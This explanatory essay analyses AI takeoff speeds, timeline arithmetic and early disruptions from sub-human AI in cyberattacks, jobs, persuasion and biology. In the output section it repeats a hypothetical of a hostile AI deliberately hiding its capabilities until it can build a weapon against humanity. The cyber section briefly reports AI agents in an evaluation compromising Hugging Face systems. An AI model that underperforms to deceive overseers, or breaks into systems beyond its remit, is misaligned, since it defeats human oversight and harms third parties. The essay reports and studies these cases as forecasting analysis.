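Christiano holds the arrival date of very powerful AI fixed and asks how much will have happened by then, whereas Yudkowsky starts from today and lets the arrival date vary.

They also disagree about how long the slightly worse AI would exist before the better one replaced it. Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors, but he doesn't think they need to last long or do much. An hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction, there was a reactor that almost had. His favourite example is that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact.

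Scott Alexander puts a rough number on the chimpanzee example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The step from chimpanzee to human took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and Christiano has a good reply to it. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. But AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they would find any easy improvement early.

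That explains why companies wouldn't ignore an easy gain they knew about, but it's less convincing for a gain nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky points out that big advances often come from small groups working away from where most of the money is, as the Wright brothers did. He adds that no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's computers was trying to build a system like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

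### Counting back from human-level AI

A simple equation shows what follows from each assumption:

S = T − D

S is the date of the first large shock, T is the date of human-level AI, and D is the lead-up in years. The dates below are examples, not forecasts. If takeoff lasts months, the lead-up is less than a year, which the table rounds up to one year.

| Combination | T | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
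| **Short timelines, fast takeoff** | 2030 | 1 | 2029 |
| **Short timelines, slow takeoff** | 2030 | 3 | 2027 |
| **Long timelines, fast takeoff** | 2045 | 1 | 2044 |
| **Long timelines, slow takeoff** | 2045 | 15 | 2030 |

Human-level AI arrives fifteen years later in the last row than in the first, but the first shock comes only one year later. A government that needs four years to prepare for that shock would have to start in 2025 in the first row and in 2026 in the last. With long timelines and a fast takeoff, it could start in 2040.

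If each extra year before human-level AI (T) adds *c* years to the lead-up (D), it delays the first shock by 1 − *c* years. Between the first and last rows, T increases by 15 years and D by 14, so *c* is about 0.93 and the first shock comes only one year later. If D had grown only from 1 to 4 years, *c* would be 0.2 and the first shock would come in 2041.

Davidson's figures suggest a value closer to 0.2 than to 0.93. If the 20% mark, where his takeoff starts, counts as the first large shock, then his takeoff is the same as the lead-up. He put only a 20% chance on it lasting more than ten years, even if human-level AI is hard to build, and his median was three years. A three-year lead-up to 2045 puts the first shock in 2042. So by this measure, long timelines would usually leave a lot of time before the first shock. The fifteen-year case requires either an unusually slow takeoff or a much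 looser definition of a shock.

Long timelines with a slow takeoff are still worth taking seriously, because even a modest probability of that combination makes an early shock more likely. In the first worked example above, the chance of short timelines is 0.60 and the chance of long timelines with a slow takeoff is 0.28. With the dates in the table, the chance of a large shock by the end of 2030 is 0.88, while the chance of human-level AI by then is only 0.60. If the lead-up in the long, slow case is five years instead of fifteen, the chance of a shock by the end of 2030 also falls to 0.60.

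A slow takeoff can have a short lead-up, because takeoff continues after human-level AI. If AI reached human level with little warning and then took twenty years to get far beyond it, takeoff would be slow but D would be short. This could happen if the steps beyond human level needed new factories or years of experiments. Slow takeoff is therefore a reason to expect early shocks only if much of the slowness comes before human-level AI.

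### Counting forward from the first shock

If the first large shock is instead fixed at 2030, the same equation becomes T = S + D, and a slower takeoff delays human-level AI. It arrives in 2031 with a lead-up of one year, in 2035 with five years, and in 2045 with fifteen. This is close to Yudkowsky's graph, in which the slow line starts rising at about the same time as the fast one but takes longer to reach the top.

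Preparations for the first shock have the same deadline in all three cases. The cases differ in how much time remains after the shock to correct mistakes, pass a second law or train more staff before human-level AI arrives. Someone who moves from expecting a one-year lead-up to expecting a fifteen-year one gains fourteen years after the shock but no extra time before it.

Whether to count back from T or forward from S depends on the evidence. An estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI is evidence about T, so it makes sense to start there and subtract the lead-up. Signs that AI is about to disrupt a large industry are evidence about S, so it makes sense to start from the shock and count forward.

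In practice, both dates shift somewhat when the lead-up changes. Useful weaker AI earns money, which attracts investment and can bring human-level AI forward. This favours Christiano's view, since a slow takeoff could then cause earlier arrival. But someone who expects years of large effects before human-level AI, and sees none yet, has reason to think it is probably still some way off. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can't draw that conclusion, because they would expect a quiet economy until nearly the end. A slow takeoff could therefore speed up AI development, even if people who expect one forecast a later arrival.

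The passage of time also tests forecasts of a long lead-up to human-level AI. If someone expects human-level AI in 2045 after fifteen years of large effects, and 2033 arrives with no large shock, they have to either shorten the lead-up to less than twelve years or move human-level AI to after 2048.

### Why very short timelines rule out a long lead-up

If no large shock has happened yet, S must be later than today. Since S = T − D, it follows that:

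D < T − today

At the end of 2026, someone who expects human-level AI at the end of 2027 can expect a lead-up of at most one year. The limit is three and a half years for human-level AI in mid-2030 and about eighteen years for the start of 2045. Someone who claims that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 after a fifteen-year lead-up is claiming that the first large shock happened in 2015.

The limit became more important this year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026, after a period of scepticism about short timelines in 2025. Anyone who predicted this and thought no large shock had happened yet had to expect a very short lead-up, however gradual they thought progress would be.

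Yudkowsky raised much the same problem in 2021, when he asked Christiano whether his prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055". If the AI field went crazy in 2025, the world would have to last until 2029 while its output doubled for Christiano's forecast to hold. Christiano answered that he would have been wrong if 2025 brought a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines that collects most of a star's energy. He added that he wouldn't trust his forecast much at that point, because its assumptions would have failed.

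A takeoff can pass Christiano's four-year test without causing four years of visible disruption. An economy that grows by 3%, 10%, 30% and 40% in successive years more than doubles, but the first year looks ordinary and the second might look like a boom. The takeoff would count as slow, yet a finance ministry might have only two years between noticing something extraordinary and the first one-year doubling.

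AI research could give even less warning. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano describes a point at which AI makes AI research as a whole move twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, all the later doublings would take 12 months in total (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). If that first doubling of research speed were also the first large shock, the lead-up would be under a year even though each step was fairly smooth. Chip shortages or slow experiments could break the pattern and lengthen the lead-up.

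Someone with very short timelines can still believe in a long lead-up by arguing that the first large shock has already happened. If it came in 2023 and human-level AI arrives in 2028, the lead-up is five years. In that case, it is too late to prepare for the first shock, and the useful deadlines are those for later shocks.

### What counts as a shock?

An economic shock needn't come at the same time as a shock to security or to a government's agenda. In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that by "things get crazy" he meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a massive expansion of chip manufacturing, and speculative rises in the value of AI companies that would fund AI research on the scale of trillions of dollars. He guessed that the world was then spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research.

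All of that could happen without most people noticing much change in their own work. Yudkowsky observed that Tesla and Bitcoin had both risen sharply in value with little effect on housing or steel production. A central bank worried about a crash in AI shares might call the investment boom a large shock years before a labour ministry saw anything unusual.

They came closer to agreement on a stricter test, 10% growth in world output within one year. Christiano thought this would very likely happen before AI became catastrophic, though perhaps too late to be a useful warning. Yudkowsky thought political opposition and regulation would make it hard to achieve, and he wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He would accept such growth as a sign that Christiano's forecast was coming true if AI clearly caused it.

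Political shocks don't have to be proportional to AI's capabilities. Yudkowsky's example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. An attack a year earlier with a tenth of the impact wouldn't have drawn a tenth of the response, so governments can ignore a series of smaller events and then suddenly change policy. They can also react strongly to something that hardly affects the economy. He imagined that within about ten years AI companions might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry and the subject of a loud moral panic. That industry would be 0.1% of a $100 trillion world economy, but it could easily occupy a legislature for a session.

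Daniel Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" to mean the moment after which people can no longer do much to affect the outcome. That moment is distinct from all of these marks and might come before the economy changes at all.

### Why output can miss slow progress

World output is a late indicator partly because of arithmetic. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and grows steadily, it makes almost no difference to the total until shortly before it dominates it. The author therefore doubts that output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year, even if the technology developed slowly.

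Alexander makes a similar point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, it produces a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, yet only the second year's growth shows up in anything a government tracks.

Regulation can delay the effects further. Yudkowsky suggests that the company whose AI ends the world might have been able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but regulators would not have approved it until a few years later. He makes the same argument about vaccines, which already take about a day to design. Most of the remaining time goes to getting permission to sell them, so faster design would add little to output under those rules.

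AI could also hide what it can do. In Alexander's example, a hostile AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to hold back for two doublings, or one year. During that year, economic growth would be lower than the AI's real abilities would allow, so the figures would mislead governments when they most needed them.

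Christiano replied to the arithmetical objection in the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Take the toy economy from earlier, in which AI output triples every year beside a constant human output of 1. If AI output is *a*, a one-year doubling of the total begins when:

(1 + 3*a*) / (1 + *a*) = 2

This gives *a* = 1, so the first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output and the total is 2. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.012, so the total grew by a factor of 2/1.012, or about 1.98, over those four years.

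That falls just short of a doubling, so on these exact numbers the takeoff counts as fast. But human output normally grows too. Growth of about 0.4% a year raises the four-year figure to 2, and 3% growth raises it to about 2.19. The takeoff then counts as slow, which is Christiano's point.

The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. If human output stays constant and AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year, total output grows about 2.85-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which easily passes the test for a slow takeoff. If AI output multiplies by 4 each year instead, the total grows only 1.5-fold over those four years, so the takeoff is fast. It is still fast with 3% growth in human output, which raises the total's growth to 1.67-fold.

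The same toy economy shows how much the choice of threshold affects the lead-up. Suppose human output stays at $100 trillion, AI output triples every year, and human-level AI arrives when AI output equals human output.

| First large shock happens when | Lead-up in years |
|---|---|
| AI output reaches $100 billion a year | 6.3 |
| AI output reaches $1 trillion a year | 4.2 |
| AI output reaches $10 trillion a year | 2.1 |
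| World output has grown 10% in one year | 1.7 |

Every row describes the same future. Lowering the threshold tenfold adds about 2.1 years to the lead-up, or about 3.3 years if AI output only doubled each year. One person may therefore expect the first shock in 2029 and another in 2033 only because they define a shock differently.

Christiano expects the real economy to change more gradually than this one, mainly because AI and people will produce more together than they would separately. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that one form of this complementarity would be enough by itself to make takeoff clearly slow. The need for chips and experiments would slow AI progress too, and investment may not keep growing at its recent pace once it reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

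However, AI may be used disproportionately for AI research. Few people work in that field, so AI equivalent to millions of workers could noticeably speed it up, long before AI matched the billions of workers in the wider economy. Adding more AI might also become more valuable as the systems improve, which would make their output grow faster than it does today.

Christiano raised his probability of fast takeoff, as defined by the four-year test, from 30% to 40–50%. But almost all of that probability was on futures close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave less than 10% to a really abrupt takeoff. Near the boundary, the label makes little practical difference, because governments would get nearly the same warning from an economy that grows 1.98-fold as from one that grows 2.02-fold.

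He suggested watching AI revenue for an earlier signal. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI becomes transformative, he thinks slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether to expect a slow takeoff depends heavily on how you value speculative investment in AI.

### Which effects come first?

A single date for "the first large shock" leaves out what kind of shock it is. In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut consider which kind might come first. AI might first speed up medical research, put many people out of work, centralise control of armies or change how people decide what to believe. Each effect has its own lead-up before human-level AI, and the early ones change who has power and what tools are available when the later ones arrive.

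They describe three possible paths.

| Path | The world when AGI arrives | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent intelligence explosion** | Much like today's, because AI had only modest effects before a sudden breakthrough | Automated safety research; perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| **Turbocharged economy** | Richer but possibly in turmoil, with many people out of work and governments struggling to keep up | Technical and legal rules for AI agents; ways to keep power balanced |
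| **Epistemics first** | AI is built into how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Ways to tell which AI tools are trustworthy; ambitious plans for coordination |

On the silent path, D is close to zero for almost every effect, and policy has to work through institutions like today's. The turbocharged economy is closer to Christiano's picture. The third path could be a large shock that barely shows up in output statistics, because GDP doesn't measure whether public judgement gets better or worse.

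Vaintrob (Lizka on the Effective Altruism Forum) argues that working out this order is at least as important as improving timeline forecasts. If people prepare only for today's world with AGI added, most of that preparation could be nearly worthless. For example, a plan that relies on persuading a reluctant legislature is poorly suited to a world where mass unemployment has already made AI the main political issue.

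There are serious arguments for focusing on the silent path anyway. Progress to AGI might be too quick for other technologies to develop and spread first, and few other people would be working on the problem in that case. Forethought's researchers don't find this very convincing, because they think today's systems are already close to the kind that could transform parts of society, that technology rarely makes big jumps, and that people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. But they wrote before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, and that measurement makes it more plausible that automated AI research will move faster than the other effects.

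According to a summary by the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra expects roughly that order. She thinks AI will automate AI research in the early 2030s and that things will then move fast. If she's right, employment figures are the wrong place for a ministry to look for its first warning. She wants companies to report what is happening inside them, partly because benchmarks aren't enough.

The order also affects how to divide effort between technical and political work. Alexander argues that people who expect a fast takeoff should work out the technical details in advance, since they won't have time for trial and error. The slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should prepare to steer governments and companies through a series of new technologies.

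People can partly choose the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Funders could speed up AI tools that help people coordinate or check claims, so that they are widely used before the most dangerous systems exist. But whoever gets such tools first could gain a large advantage. One commenter on Vaintrob's post worried that an authoritarian government could use superior strategic insight to entrench itself permanently, perhaps without the public learning that the technology existed. Vaintrob shares this worry and thinks that unequal access to the tools matters, as well as what they do.

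Forethought's researchers see a case for putting more work into the early effects, because these are easier to predict and because people can work on the later ones after the first transformation, probably with far more help from AI. But the earliest effects may also be the smallest, and some later ones need long preparation. If AI disrupts customer service in 2028 and could help people make biological weapons by 2031, a biosecurity system that takes four years to set up has to be started by 2027, before the first of those shocks.

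## Can AI weaker than humans cause major disruption?

AI weaker than humans has already caused local harm, most clearly through cyberattacks, but as of December 2026 nobody has shown that it has caused a society-wide shock. In a long, slow takeoff, the early shocks would have to come from this kind of AI because human-level AI would still be years away. The likelihood of such shocks depends on what this AI does well and on how many people have to agree before anyone can use it for something important.

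### What "weaker" means

Here, AI counts as weaker than humans if it still fails at a substantial share of cognitive work, even if it beats experts at the rest. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI easily completes some tasks that people find hard but struggles with others that people do quickly. On the institute's biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models now score far higher. The institute adds that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful in a laboratory as a PhD researcher.

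How much disruption AI can cause depends on which tasks it can do, and an average over all tasks would hide this. An accounting firm can't dismiss all its accountants because AI does 80% of their work very well, since somebody has to do the other 20%. But a criminal who can already choose a victim and spend the money may need AI only to get the money from the victim.

Long tasks can also make AI look harmless until shortly before it isn't. Suppose a task has *n* steps, AI completes each one with probability *q*, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then:

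*P* = *q*^*n*

If a task has 32 steps, an AI that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes the task about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes slightly more than half the time. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see almost no successes and then, after a fairly ordinary improvement, a system that often works.

### Four routes to disruption

A mediocre AI system can have a large effect if it is cheap enough to use many times. A skilled team that attacks 10 companies and gets into half of them has 5 successes, while an AI system that gets in only 2% of the time has 100 on average if its operator can afford 5,000 attempts. Low cost also makes small targets worth attacking. If an attempt costs a hundredth as much, it can be profitable to attack a company with a hundredth as much to steal.

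AI can also cause disruption through superhuman skill in one field, if other things depend on that field. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without disrupting the economy. Finding software flaws is a more dangerous skill because banks, hospitals and power companies all depend on software. A system that found flaws much faster than people could fix them might do widespread damage, even if it were worse than people at most other work.

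Third, an AI weaker than humans could cause major disruption if it is faulty and many users rely on it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use different scheduling tools, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On a typical day about 10 hospitals have trouble, and the others can help. If all 1,000 use the same tool, the average is still 10 a day, but they all have trouble on the same day, about one day in 100.

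Finally, people can deliberately misuse AI to cause harm. The AI needs no goals of its own and little judgement, because the person supplies both. It only has to supply what the person lacks, such as programming skill, fluent English or time. Misuse often relies on AI's low cost or its skill at a narrow task, so one attack can involve several of these routes.

### Cyberattacks in tests

The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether AI can carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates it would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the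 next best model.

By May 2026 a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system and which no model had completed before. By the formula above, going from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 on a 32-step task requires the success rate per step to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%. (That is a crude model. It predicts an average of about 18 steps for the earlier version, fewer than the 22 the institute observed.)

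Attackers can gain some ability by paying for more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power used during an attack added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau.

These results show what the models can do in easy conditions. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests didn't penalize the models for actions that would set off alarms. The institute also gave the models access to the network at the start. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access, but it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

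### Cyberattacks in the world

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An opinion article in Daily Maverick cautions against reading too much into an unusual test with reduced safeguards.

Criminals and spies have also used AI agents deliberately. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available tool that uses AI models to automate several phases of a break-in. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing. According to the text of the warning in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers had used it since at least August, and it let people with little technical expertise attack many targets at once. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

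The FBI mentions more than 2,250 customers of organisations linked to one backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this figure counts attempted access, not confirmed breaches. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the attackers had compromised, or about 7% of the attempts, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. iAfrica also reports that a Chinese espionage group used the tool against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine, or about 4%. Both victim counts are minimums and come second-hand. Still, a low success rate across many attempts is what you'd expect if AI mainly reduces the effort each attack takes.

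Governments were among the victims. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and took several applications offline. According to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), the Commission's spokesperson called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" and said investigators had so far found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, and Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) lists payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements among those affected. This was a serious nuisance for the Commission's staff, but hardly anyone else in Europe probably noticed.

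Switzerland's cybersecurity office confirmed its first five cases of cyberattacks using AI agents in November. Attackers got into systems in four of them, according to Pplware's *Suíça confirma primeiros ciberataques com IA a infraestruturas críticas*. Three attacks targeted critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and drinking water, and two of those succeeded. The office's director reported no major outages, according to Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten*.

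In late November, an attack disrupted some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating this as a completed forensic finding. Regular payments continued. If the attack had stopped them, millions of households could have gone without money in the same week, which would have been much closer to a society-wide shock.

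Some of the victims might have suffered a conventional attack without AI, perhaps later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it also says that none of the weaknesses involved are new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI has instead changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks. Only the attacks that would not have happened otherwise count as AI's effect, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many there were.

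Official totals don't yet show a wave of serious incidents. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It counted 204 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. That looks like a fall of about 60%, though the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents. The newer count also ends on 31 August, just before the rise the NCSC describes, so the next annual figure will be a much better test.

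A bigger shock is plausible. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the NCSC expects AI-powered malware to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. It cites the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as an example of severe and prolonged disruption to the wider economy. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, but nobody has yet shown an AI-assisted attack doing damage on that scale. The NCSC's language has become more urgent, and in December it published a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

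### Jobs

The most discussed figure on jobs comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who analysed payroll records for millions of American workers. Daily Maverick reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations.

The 19% is the gap in young people's employment between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had risen from 100 to 105, a 19% gap would put the exposed occupations at about 85. If it had fallen from 100 to 95, they would be at about 77. Much of the gap appears to come from employers hiring fewer people. Similarly, French researchers found that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen 28% since late 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 8% in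 the least exposed.

Newer research in France, Germany and Sweden suggests that hiring is also slowing for jobs exposed to AI that need several years' experience. A slowdown confined to beginners could be temporary, but one that spreads to experienced workers would look more like AI replacing skilled labour.

Remote work is another possible explanation, because the tasks that AI does well and the jobs that people can do from home are both mostly done at a screen. An employer who finds it hard to train beginners remotely, or who can hire an experienced person in another country, might hire fewer young people even without AI. Researchers could test this by comparing occupations that are equally easy to do from home but differ in their exposure to AI. If the gap disappeared in that comparison, AI would probably not be the main cause. Technology firms that hired too many people during the pandemic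 and then cut back could also produce a similar pattern.

Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI controls for a recession that hits both equally, but not for other causes that hit the exposed jobs harder. The studies therefore show a real difference between groups of workers but don't establish how much of it AI caused.

Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, the effect on a whole economy could be small. If, for illustration, young workers in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, the gap would amount to about 0.4% of all jobs. That would hurt those workers and could damage their careers for years, but it would be hard to see in monthly unemployment figures. Widespread unemployment hasn't appeared. The jobs evidence therefore points to probable harm to one group, with a disputed cause, rather than a society-wide shock.

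### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested AI against human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championship level. AI persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

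AI's advantage seems to come from speed, which lets it put much more information into a conversation. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching. So AI can gain this advantage by producing relevant facts faster than anyone can type, without deeper insight into what people believe.

The last experiment measured donations, which are better evidence than a change of opinion on a questionnaire. AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate to Save the Children. But all of this happened in text, and canvassers who usually work on doorsteps may be less persuasive when typing.

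These results are far from showing that AI could change an election. Participants in an experiment have agreed to have the conversation, but voters can leave it. Opposing campaigns can use the same models, which would cancel some of the effect, and some people would forget the argument before polling day. But a campaign could hold a million of these conversations at once, and a small average effect could change the result of an election decided by half a percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues show a superhuman capability in one kind of conversation, but not that anyone has used it to do political harm at scale.

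### Biology

In biology, the worry is that AI could help a person with little training make something dangerous. An AI's high scores on written questions are weak evidence for this, because laboratory work also takes practical skill, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to apply the answer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether access to large language models improved the work of 153 novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers registered the design and statistical analysis in advance, and independent assessors judged the results. The trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. It is the best public evidence available, because earlier hands-on studies were rare and usually involved ten people or fewer, or lasted only a short time.

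The trial doesn't show that AI gives no help. If the two groups were the same size and 10% of the people without AI succeeded, AI would have had to raise the rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial could easily have missed a smaller improvement, which might still matter if many people tried.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now about a year and a half old. A newer model might give better instructions or notice a mistake that an older one missed. Until somebody repeats the trial with current models, the claim that they help novices in the laboratory is only a reasonable suspicion, though it is at least as well supported as the claim that they don't.

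A lack of incidents is less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity. Frequent small cyberattacks let defenders watch the problem grow. A biological attack could be rare and very large, so a government would learn little about the next year's risk from years without one.

### One fault, many users

There is little evidence that a shared AI fault can cause disruption. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project describes an untested update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, that led it to produce abusive posts for hours. Everyone who used Grok got the faulty version at the same time. The company briefly took Grok down, and after it was restored, users went back to asking it factual questions. The posts were offensive, but no essential service, such as a water supply, depended on Grok.

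The same essay mentions press reports that AI might have suggested the formula behind President Trump's tariffs, since four popular models recommended much the same calculation when asked. The government denied using AI for the formula. If officials in many countries took advice from a few similar models, they could all make the same mistake, and it would be hard to notice because each would see the others agreeing. That is a good reason to worry about dependence on a few models, but the tariff story doesn't prove that it has already caused harm.

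Ordinary software provides better examples of how much can depend on a single supplier. In November 2026, hackers used a flaw in one website-optimisation platform to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026). Outages also hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks within a few days of each other. Stanton reports that no evidence has linked these outages to ARTEX, and officials haven't said that AI or a cyberattack caused them. As more services are built on AI models, many could come to depend on a single AI supplier in the same way, but a major failure of that kind hasn't happened yet.

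### Does slow diffusion give people time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, call AI a "normal technology". They argue that its large effects will take decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sees a big gap between AI models and the products built on them, because tests of a model don't show whether anyone will find the product useful.

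Their evidence comes largely from high-stakes decisions. They collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as in criminal sentencing and child protection, and found that most rely on simple techniques that are decades old. Safety is one reason newer techniques spread slowly. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because each expansion had to be safe enough before the next could begin.

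They also distinguish between how many people use AI and how intensively they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At that rate, even if use rose to 20% of working hours, productivity would rise by only about 5% in total, less than three years of ordinary growth at 2% a year.

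The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may reject an official prediction tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can adopt a general-purpose chatbot without a purchasing committee or a training course because they use it roughly as they would a colleague. The project also argues that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since a single session could settle a government's tariff policy.

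Like ChatGPT's early sign-ups, these figures are evidence that people get access to AI quickly, but not that medicine or law changes quickly. So Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument so far about most of the economy. But the AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armies, and it accepts that factories face higher barriers. Its argument is strongest for AI companies, which know how to use their own models and needn't wait for customers to do so. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic supports that part of the argument.

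Much of the disagreement goes away if you ask who has to agree before AI can have a given effect. Before AI can replace an insurance department, managers have to redesign the work, customers have to accept the change, and regulators and lawyers have to decide who is liable for errors. Staff may also resist. Each of these groups can delay the change, so slow diffusion gives workers and governments real protection.

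Hiring is a partial exception. A firm may need to reorganise before it can replace experienced staff, but it can stop recruiting beginners without anyone's agreement. If managers expect AI to do junior work in two years, they may leave posts empty now. Slow diffusion could therefore protect people who already have jobs much better than people looking for their first one. The American and French figures fit this pattern, though AI may not be the cause.

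Attackers need even less permission, since they don't have to satisfy a regulator and their victims don't have to adopt anything. They do need access to a capable model, but the wait for one is getting shorter. The AI Security Institute finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now trail the best models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. A company can restrict access to its own model, but that may delay attackers by only about half a year.

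Slow diffusion can make cyberattacks worse, because defences also spread slowly. The Swiss authorities recommend installing critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, but many power companies and factories run old equipment that they can't easily update. AI can also help defenders. A British pilot project used it to find hundreds of potential issues in government code, but somebody still has to fix them. An agency with a skilled security team can do that in days, while a small hospital may take months, and attackers can choose to target the hospital.

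Persuasion and biology fall between these extremes. A persuasion campaign doesn't need the approval of the people it targets, but it needs a way to reach them, and a social network can close its accounts. A person who wants to misuse biology needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice. How long these physical barriers last depends more on suppliers and laboratories than on how fast firms adopt AI.

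Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also compatible with acting on the harms of current AI. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, their case doesn't extend to laws on present problems such as misinformation, deepfakes and job displacement. Someone can expect an economic transformation to take until the 2050s and still want stronger rules on computer security next year.

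### Which disruptions are likely before human-level AI?

| Area | Shown by the end of 2026 | A society-wide shock from AI weaker than humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | Capability in tests; local harm to firms and governments | Plausible within a few years |
| **Jobs** | Weaker hiring of young people in exposed work; cause disputed | Plausible, but probably gradual |
| **Persuasion** | Superhuman capability in text conversations | Possible in a close election; no evidence of one yet |
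| **Biological misuse** | High scores on written tests; no significant effect in the one large laboratory trial | Plausible because of the possible scale; little direct evidence |
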